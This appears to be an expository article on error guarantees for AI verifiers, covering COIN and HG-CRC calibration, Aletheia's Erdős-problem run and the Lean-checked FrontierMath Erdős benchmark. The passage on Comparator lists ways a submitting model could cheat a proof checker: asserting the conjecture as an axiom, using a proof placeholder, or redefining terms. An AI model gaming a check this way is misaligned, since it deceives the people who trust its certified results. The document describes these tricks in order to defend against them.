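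On Humanity's Last Exam, nine of Theoria's 105 certified answers disagreed with the answer key, an observed error rate of 8.6%. The upper bound is 14.5%, so this run would not support a promise of at most 10% error. Supporting that promise with 105 certified answers would require five errors or fewer. On GPQA Diamond, Theoria had one error among 34 certified answers, which gives a bound of 13.2%. The two bounds are almost the same, although the observed error rates differ by a factor of three.

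These bounds differ slightly from the Wilson limits given earlier because they are exact and one-sided, while Wilson's interval is approximate and two-sided. A one-sided bound is enough here because only an error rate above the limit matters.

Wang and colleagues also test a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed error r̂:

r̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/2m),

where δ is the accepted risk of failure, here 0.05. It is quicker to compute but much looser. For nine errors in 105 it gives 20.5%, and a claim of at most 5% error would need 600 accepted answers without a mistake.

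### Many thresholds, one calibration set

The 95% confidence applies to a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the graded answers. If a procedure tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, each unsafe threshold it tries could pass by luck. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Real thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the chance is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

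One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tested. For 100 thresholds, each test may fail only 0.05% of the time, and a 5% error limit requires 149 error-free answers instead of 59.

COIN avoids this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stopping at the first failure. It can select an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one in the sequence passes. That single test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so no correction is necessary. However, an unlucky run of errors at a strict threshold can end the search early, as in the example above.

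Wang and colleagues require every stricter threshold to pass as well. If all scores are different, the strictest threshold accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. Taken literally, the rule would then accept nothing. The search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers to make a low bound possible, and that threshold must be chosen without looking at which answers were correct.

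Geifman and El-Yaniv used the same exact bound for image classifiers in 2017, with a different search. Their procedure sorts the calibration images by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is within the limit, it tests a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 images the search takes 13 tests, so each gets a thirteenth of the allowed failure probability. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit would require 109 error-free answers, compared with 149 for a search over 100 thresholds.

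Their proof treats the tested thresholds as fixed, but the search chooses each one using earlier results on the same labels. The argument still holds if the true error never falls as the threshold loosens. Otherwise, dividing the risk by 13 may not be enough.

Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the procedure at 99.9% confidence for 38 combinations of network, task and limit. The error on separate test images was below the limit in every case. On CIFAR-100, the classifier answered 59.5% of the images with a 10% limit and 21.3% with a 2% limit. For ImageNet, they highlight almost 60% coverage with a 2% limit, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable.

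However, the bounds they print are lower than those their formula gives. On ImageNet, the network accepted about 14,845 calibration images and got about 269 wrong. At 99.9% confidence and with the correction for 15 tests, the upper bound is about 2.3%, not 2.0%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 1% limit, it is about 1.5%. The test results are still good evidence that the thresholds worked on these images, but the stated confidence appears too high.

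### What COIN achieved

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on 10,956 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and 2,000 from TriviaQA. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families. They also tested five vision-language models on MMVet, a set of 218 questions about images. In the standard setup, they randomly assigned half of the questions to calibration and half to testing, and repeated this 100 times.

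The table gives the average test error for Qwen2.5-14B at five limits. Each ratio is the number of calibration questions to the number of test questions.

| Benchmark | Ratio | Limit 15% | Limit 17% | Limit 19% | Limit 21% | Limit 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1:1 | 14.2% | 16.1% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1:9 | 13.1% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| TriviaQA | 1:1 | 12.6% | 14.7% | 16.9% | 18.6% | 19.1% |
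| TriviaQA | 1:9 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 17.0% |

Every average is below its limit. For limits up to 21%, the margin is largest for TriviaQA with a ratio of 1:9, where only 200 questions were available for calibration. A smaller calibration set requires a larger margin, so the system declines more answers than it would with a larger set.

On CommonsenseQA, the error stops rising at 16.5% because COIN then accepts every answer. The model meets a limit of 19% without any selection. Meeting even the 15% limit requires only a small improvement, so these results are weak evidence of how COIN would perform with a limit of 5% or 1%.

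At the 15% limit, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers on CommonsenseQA, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. Conformal alignment trains a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct and then compares each new answer with the calibration set. Wang and colleagues report a similar advantage for COIN on TriviaQA, up to 40 points at a 19% limit.

Their way of averaging makes these figures hard to interpret. If a trial's test error exceeded the limit, they recorded its share of correct answers kept as zero. Conformal alignment aims to keep the error within the limit *on average*. A method that does this with no margin will exceed the limit in about half of the trials and lose about half of its score. This could account for much of the difference.

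The same rule probably explains why, with Vicuna-13B and a limit of 25%, the looser Hoeffding bound scored 92% and the exact bound only 79%. On the same calibration data, the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one, so it can't lead COIN to accept more answers. It can score higher only because its larger margin results in fewer trials recorded as zero. Reporting two separate figures, the share of correct answers kept and the share of trials over the limit, would show both effects.

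### What the guarantee covers

COIN's guarantee applies to the average error over all questions that the system would accept from the same source as the calibration set. An individual accepted answer can still have an error probability above the limit, and the error rate in a particular batch of accepted answers can exceed it.

The difference matters when researchers check such a guarantee on test data, because the measured test error also varies by chance. Suppose the calibration and test sets contain equal numbers of accepted answers, and the bound at the chosen threshold is exactly at the limit. The true error rate will then exceed the limit about 5% of the time, but the measured test error will exceed it about 12% of the time.

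Salem and colleagues found about this rate when they calibrated a single threshold for each of three small language models on half of ARC-Challenge and tested it on the other half. With an error limit of 10%, the test error exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits, although the target was 5%. They attribute the excess to the bound being loose with only about 586 calibration questions, but a loose bound would make violations rarer. Noise in the test half is a more likely cause. Their procedure may also contribute, because it tries 100 thresholds and takes the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried.

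Some related methods offer a weaker guarantee. *LEC* constrains the expected numbers of errors and accepted answers. It requires E[S(W − α)] ≤ 0, where S is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and α is the limit. This is the same as an error rate of at most α among accepted answers. But an expectation can also average over possible calibration sets, in which case a good result from one set can offset a bad result from another. COIN limits how often a bad result can occur.

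The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. For TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if a sentence-comparison model scored its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. A 15% limit therefore means that at most 15% of accepted answers fail this test. If the similarity model passes wrong answers, the share that a person would call wrong can exceed 15%.

Salem and colleagues studied grading mistakes by flipping calibration labels at random. With 5% of the labels flipped, coverage for the model Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and no trial exceeded the limit. With 10% flipped, coverage was 8.5%. They conclude that label noise makes the method more cautious. This is true of random flips when most answers are correct, because more correct answers get marked wrong than wrong answers get marked correct. If 7% of accepted answers are wrong, flipping 5% of the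 labels raises the apparent error rate to 11.3%. A grader that mainly overlooks errors would lower the apparent error rate, and the procedure would accept too many answers.

### Groups of questions and changes in the mix

The average error can stay within the limit while the error on one group of questions is far above it. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers are to easy questions, and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are to hard questions, and half of those are wrong. The overall error is 9.5%, which is within a limit of 10%. If hard questions later make up 30% of the accepted answers, the overall error rises to 18.5%, even though the system answers each kind of question as well as before.

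Salem and colleagues produced a milder version of this shift on ARC-Challenge. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, calibrated on equal numbers of each, and tested on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. The average error for Qwen was 9.9%, so many of these violations were small. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the violation rates were 0%, 0% and 11%.

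They had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score, so the shift added questions with high scores. To check whether this caused the failures, they repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model's score. A single threshold then failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. The problem therefore does not depend on using the same score to define difficulty and to set the threshold.

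Separate thresholds need enough graded questions in every group. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves exact guarantees on expected loss for groups that do not overlap, but it sets each group's threshold using only that group's calibration data, so data from other groups can't make up for a small sample. With the exact binomial bound, a group needs at least 29 accepted calibration answers to meet a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, even if all of them are correct.

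Testing many groups also raises the chance that at least one threshold is unsafe. Salem and colleagues' method, HG-CRC, addresses both problems by arranging the groups in a hierarchy. On ARC-Challenge, the hierarchy has a threshold for each difficulty level and broader thresholds for all questions. The system first checks a new answer against the threshold for its own level. If the answer fails, or if that level had too little data to set a threshold, the system tries the broader ones. Most of the confident answers have been accepted by then, so the broader thresholds must be calibrated only on the remaining questions. HG-CRC also divides the allowed 5% risk among all the groups.

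The table compares HG-CRC with a single threshold when the mix of questions does not change.

| Model | Method | Average error | Coverage | Trials over the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single threshold | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HG-CRC | 1.8% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single threshold | 6.7% | 69.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HG-CRC | 2.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Single threshold | 5.4% | 29.4% | 9.4% |
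| Gemma-3-4B | HG-CRC | 2.5% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

HG-CRC removed the violations for two of the models, but with it Qwen gave about 32 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and only five fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about six times the benefit of a correct one. The error of 1.8% is also far below the 10% the user was willing to accept.

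To find out whether the hierarchy or the lower coverage was responsible, Salem and colleagues gave the single threshold the same coverage as HG-CRC and compared how often each method exceeded the limit at its worst difficulty level. For Qwen, both did so in 1.0% of trials. The results were also nearly equal for the other models, except that under the shifted mix HG-CRC did better for Gemma, with 5.4% against 8.6%. At its usual, higher coverage, the single threshold had left at least one difficulty level over the limit in 70% to 96% of trials, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. HG-CRC is still useful because it finds a safe coverage automatically, and the single threshold in this comparison relied on the coverage it found.

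The formal guarantee also holds in full only for a version that calibrates each level of the hierarchy on separate questions. The version in the table reuses the same questions across levels, which adds an allowance to the risk, below 1% on average but as high as 34% in the worst case on ARC-Challenge. Zero violations in 500 trials would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.6% if the trials were independent, but they all reuse the same 1,172 questions.

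Changes other than the mix of questions can also invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen to reason before answering, the old threshold produced an error of 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error to 6.7%, but also lowered coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. For Llama and Gemma, the same change of prompt made the old threshold too strict, with errors of 4.3% and 4.8%. The prompt alone was therefore not enough to predict whether the old threshold would be too loose or too strict.

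### Meeting a limit by declining almost everything

A system that accepts no answers never exceeds its error limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, a single threshold with a 10% limit accepted nothing from Qwen or Gemma, which both got more than 56% of the answers wrong. The single threshold accepted 9.1% of Llama's answers, and HG-CRC accepted 2.7%.

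Too little calibration data can make an error limit impossible to meet, as can confident mistakes. Salem and colleagues tested Llama with the same error limit but calibrated on different numbers of ARC-Challenge questions. With 25 calibration questions Llama could answer nothing, with 50 it answered 27.7%, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

Group measures can also hide low coverage. Salem and colleagues report the largest amount by which any group's error exceeds the limit, but they leave out groups with no accepted answers. A system could therefore decline every hard question and still have a perfect score. They recommend monitoring each group's coverage as well as its error, because a group on which the model is less accurate will usually receive fewer answers under the same limit.

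## Open Erdős problems: when correct answers are rare

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, many of them in number theory and combinatorics, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects in an online database. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), they have become an informal benchmark for AI in mathematics. They are also an extreme test for a verifier, because most proposed solutions are wrong and there is no answer key. Even if a verifier does well on ordinary benchmarks, most of the solutions it certifies here can be wrong.

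### How rare correct answers lower precision

The odds formula from the first section can be rewritten to give certified precision directly. If s is the share of the solver's correct answers that a verifier certifies, f the share of the wrong ones (β and α there) and A the solver's overall accuracy, then

P = sA / (sA + f(1 − A)).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers and a verifier with s = 90% and f = 10%. The last column shows how low f would have to be for a precision of 90%, with s unchanged.

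| Solver's accuracy | Certified: correct / wrong | Precision | Ratio of wrong rates, declined to certified | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 / 20 | 97.3% | 25.6 | 40% |
| 50% | 450 / 50 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 / 80 | 69.2% | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 45 / 95 | 32.1% | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9 / 99 | 8.3% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, but its precision falls from 97% when the solver is right on 80% of the questions to 32% when it is right on 5%. At 5%, the verifier examines 950 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and it certifies 95 of the wrong answers and 45 of the correct ones. Certifying all 50 correct answers would raise precision only to 34%, while cutting f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 83%.

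The ratio of wrong rates also falls, because nearly all answers in both groups are wrong. A ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence against a verifier when the solver is usually wrong.

### How Aletheia screened 700 problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. A generator produces a solution, a verifier checks it in ordinary mathematical prose, and a third component revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

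In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They did not have enough experts to check 700 solutions, so mathematicians graded only those that passed the verifier.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Solutions that passed the verifier | 212 | |
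| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | |
| Graded as correct or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Of these 13, already in the literature | 8 | 4.0% |
| Of these 13, apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

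Coverage is 212/700, or 30.3%. Precision is 31.5% if a correct answer only has to be a valid proof under some reading of the problem, 6.5% if it must answer the question Erdős meant, and 2.5% if it must also be new. The 95% Wilson interval for the 6.5% figure is 3.8% to 10.8%. Counting all 12 ambiguous solutions as correct would raise that figure to 11.8%.

The human graders also filtered the answers in stages. Most of the first graders did not specialise in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to leave a manageable number for the experts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the first graders' judgements noisier. The experts then concentrated on 27 candidates. Any sound proof that the first graders rejected would probably have gone unnoticed, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

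A precision of 6.5% would be far too low for releasing the answers directly. Under the penalty score from the Humanity's Last Exam section, releasing them would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct answer were more than 14 times the harm of a wrong one. That precision may be acceptable for choosing which solutions experts should read. The experts had to grade about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question, and 40 for each one that seemed new.

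### Valid proofs of the wrong question

Aletheia often proved something other than what Erdős had meant. It was not given the definitions on Bloom's site, so it confused different valid meanings of technical terms, such as two operations that mathematicians both call convolution. Other problems were too easy because their statements, on the website or in Erdős's own papers, omitted a condition or contained an error.

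Problem 75 shows how hard such errors can be to find. The problem's statement in the database matched a 1995 paper by Erdős, but he had misstated his own question in that paper. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, which was non-trivial, and Feng and colleagues learned only from outside experts that it was not the problem Erdős had intended.

A second paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model tends to choose whichever reading of a problem is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody intended it. A verifier built on the same model may accept the same reading and so fail to reject the proof.

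### Correct solutions that were not new

Eight of the solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of them there. For the other three, it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also points out. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising the question was Erdős's.

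The database's "open" label therefore doesn't reliably show that a solution is new. Sawhney and Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), had already listed published solutions to ten problems that the database did not mark as solved. All eight of Aletheia's finds are useful to someone maintaining the database because they correct its records, but they are not evidence that an AI system can solve problems nobody has solved before.

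The number of apparently new solutions fell as people searched the literature more thoroughly, from as many as nine before the final checks to five in the first paper. The second paper reclassifies problem 935 as a rediscovery, which leaves four. Precision for new results fell from 4.5% to 2.5% and then to 2.0%, although nobody had found a mistake in the proofs. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still lists five new solutions and eight known ones.

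Even the four new solutions were modest. The second paper uses a scale from level 0, suitable for a contest or a doctoral student's exercise, to level 4, a landmark breakthrough. Three of the solutions are at level 0. The solution to problem 1051 is at level 1, which is still below the standard of a research paper, though human mathematicians and AI systems later generalised it into one.

### What the 488 declined problems could contain

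Aletheia did not return a solution to the other 488 problems. Feng and colleagues report no grading for these attempts, so declined accuracy and recall are unknown. The published counts still set some limits on both when the 12 ambiguous solutions are left out and the rest are judged against the intended question.

The verifier passed 187 wrong solutions. If all 488 declined attempts were also wrong, there were 675 wrong attempts and f was 27.7%. If some of the 488 were correct, there were fewer wrong attempts and f was higher, so f was at least 27.7%. To reach 50% precision with the same 13 correct solutions, the verifier could have passed at most 13 wrong ones, or 1.9% of the 675.

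The asymmetry between certified and declined answers is also limited, because 93.5% of the certified solutions were wrong. Even if every declined attempt were wrong, the wrong rate for declined attempts would be only 6.5 percentage points higher, or 1.07 times as high.

But recall could have almost any value. If five of the 488 declined attempts were correct (about 1%), the verifier certified 13 of 18 correct solutions, or 72%. If 24 were correct (about 5%), it certified 13 of 37, or 35%. Grading a random sample of the declined attempts would narrow this range, but the sample would have to be large because correct answers are rare. If experts graded 100 and found none correct, 12 of the 488 could still plausibly be correct, and recall could be as low as 52%.

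The second paper compares Aletheia with Deep Think, run without the generate-and-check cycle, on the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computation per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia solved. Deep Think might have solved some of the other 687.

### Aletheia on easier problems

Aletheia was much more precise on problems that it could usually solve. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it returned 29 solutions with an accuracy of 98.3%. Multiplying this accuracy by the coverage of 29/30 gives 95.0%, which matches the reported overall score of 95.07% within rounding, so the missing solution counted as zero. The score must include partial credit, because no whole number of correct solutions out of 30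 would produce it.

On FutureMath Basic, an internal benchmark of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems and was more than 82% accurate on those. If the true values are close to these bounds and missing solutions count as wrong, its overall accuracy was about 49%.

The decline from 98% to 82% and then to 6.5% is what the base-rate formula would predict, but the three tests do not isolate the effect of the base rate, because the Erdős run used a substantially weaker model than the January 2026 one, and s and f probably change with the difficulty of the problems.

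InfoQ (2026) quotes DeepMind researchers who see reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy. Aletheia made this trade on FutureMath Basic. On the Erdős problems, it withheld more than two-thirds of its attempts, but most of the answers it returned were still wrong.

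### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 conjectures and a fixed budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) replaced the prose verifier with a proof checker. They were also responding to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A list of solved problems doesn't show how many were attempted, so they chose the problems in advance and reported every result.

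Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had already studied most of them closely, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for the obscure problems that Aletheia solved.

Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. It worked without human help or internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

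A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (2.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also resolved the same two conjectures in all eight of its further attempts, and every success cost less than $300. The other models' failures on these two are therefore unlikely to be bad luck alone. Without the further attempts, a difference of two conjectures could easily be luck, since two coin tosses come out the same half of the time.

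The score also depended on how Adamczewski and Bloom calculated costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a valid disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. Astra was also shown too large a remaining budget during its attempts, which might have affected how it worked.

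They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Including these, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

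Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each (172 in total), and Astra resolved none of them. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, or 7.4%, but this rate is not comparable with the 2.9% from the fixed-budget run, because extra attempts and money give a system more chances to succeed.

With a proof checker, extra attempts can add correct results without adding wrong ones. A verifier that reads prose lacks this advantage, as the retries in prover-verifier deliberation showed.

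### What a proof checker guarantees

Adamczewski and Bloom accepted a submission only if it passed Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator allows for the possibility that the submitter is trying to cheat.

The verifier starts with a trusted copy of the conjecture and compiles the model's submission in an isolated environment. It then checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, using the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference. A model therefore cannot succeed by adding the conjecture as an axiom, using Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

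If the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment work correctly, f is zero for the formal statement. The base-rate formula then gives a precision of 100% for any accuracy above zero. This makes a proof checker especially useful for open problems, where correct answers are so rare that even a small f can make an ordinary verifier's precision very low.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Problem 74 asks about infinite graphs in which any n points form a graph that can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) connections, where f(n) grows with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours however slowly f(n) grows. Astra's formal proof shows that, for some slowly growing f(n), three colours always suffice. The argument also seems to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n, but the formal proof does not include this claim.

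A checked proof can also leave a mathematician with little understanding. Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this, but its proof does not show how large n has to be for a given fraction to fail. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions and describes them as placeholders until experts produce full papers. Even establishing how the proof for problem 571 relates to earlier work will take time.

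A proof checker can also reject a correct argument or never receive it. The proof may depend on standard theorems missing from Lean's library, and recreating them can take more work than the new argument. This lowers s, the share of correct solutions that get certified, without affecting precision. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

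### Whether the formal statement matches the question

Someone still has to translate the original question into Lean. For 50 of the 68 conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. Software produced the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked that each was faithful to the original.

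Bloom knows these problems unusually well, so his review is a serious safeguard, but Lean cannot confirm his judgement. The paper describes checking every one of the 18 new statements, but for the others it relies on the library's contributors and on Bloom's choice between versions.

The benchmark's 68 conjectures represent 65 numbered problems, because two of the problems are split into separate conjectures. One is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each value, so proving one would immediately disprove the other two. The other problem has two parts, with a conjecture for each.

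A few bad translations can account for a large share of a system's certified results, because errors that make a conjecture easier also make the system more likely to resolve it. Suppose translation errors made two of the 68 statements easy, which is only 3% of the benchmark. If a system resolved those two and only two correctly translated conjectures, half of its certified results would not answer the original questions.

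Adamczewski and Bloom report that in an earlier project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a formal proof-search agent on 353 statements and resolved nine, which belonged to seven Erdős problems. All nine proofs were valid in Lean, but only four of the seven problems (57%) were unambiguously solved. In one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another, while a third version remains open.

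### Why the asymmetry is unknown

For the fixed-budget run, the certified row of the two-by-two table has two correct answers and no wrong ones. The declined row has 66 attempts, which are not split into correct and wrong. Certified precision is therefore 100% for the formal statements and coverage is 2.9%, but overall accuracy, recall and the gap between certified and declined answers can't be calculated without knowing how many declined attempts were correct.

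A declined attempt may contain a wrong argument, an unfinished one, or a correct one that the model could not formalise in time. An attempt may also fail because neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms. The published counts are consistent with any gap from zero, if every declined attempt contained a correct but unformalised argument, to 100 points, if every one contained a wrong argument. Whatever the gap, the ratio has no finite value because no certified answer was wrong.

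Counting all failures as wrong would mostly measure the budget. The attempt on problem 1, for example, was a failure at $300 but produced a valid disproof at $405. The other two attempts on problem 548 also failed, although the successful proof was surprisingly short.

Later solutions provide part of the missing answer key. By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. If these include Astra's five, at least 12 of the conjectures it failed to resolve in the reported tests were solvable by then. Experts could now check whether the model's failed attempts on those 12 took a sound approach. Those attempts would not represent all the failures, because the problems solved first are probably easier than the rest.

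Another approach is to use problems whose solutions exist but have never been public. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, takes such problems from its contributors' own research. In the second round, described by Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The referees could judge an unsuccessful argument instead of recording only that it had failed. If a system also submitted the solutions its own verifier had declined, referees could fill in both rows of the table. This would require expert time for every new system, because referees have to grade its solutions from scratch.
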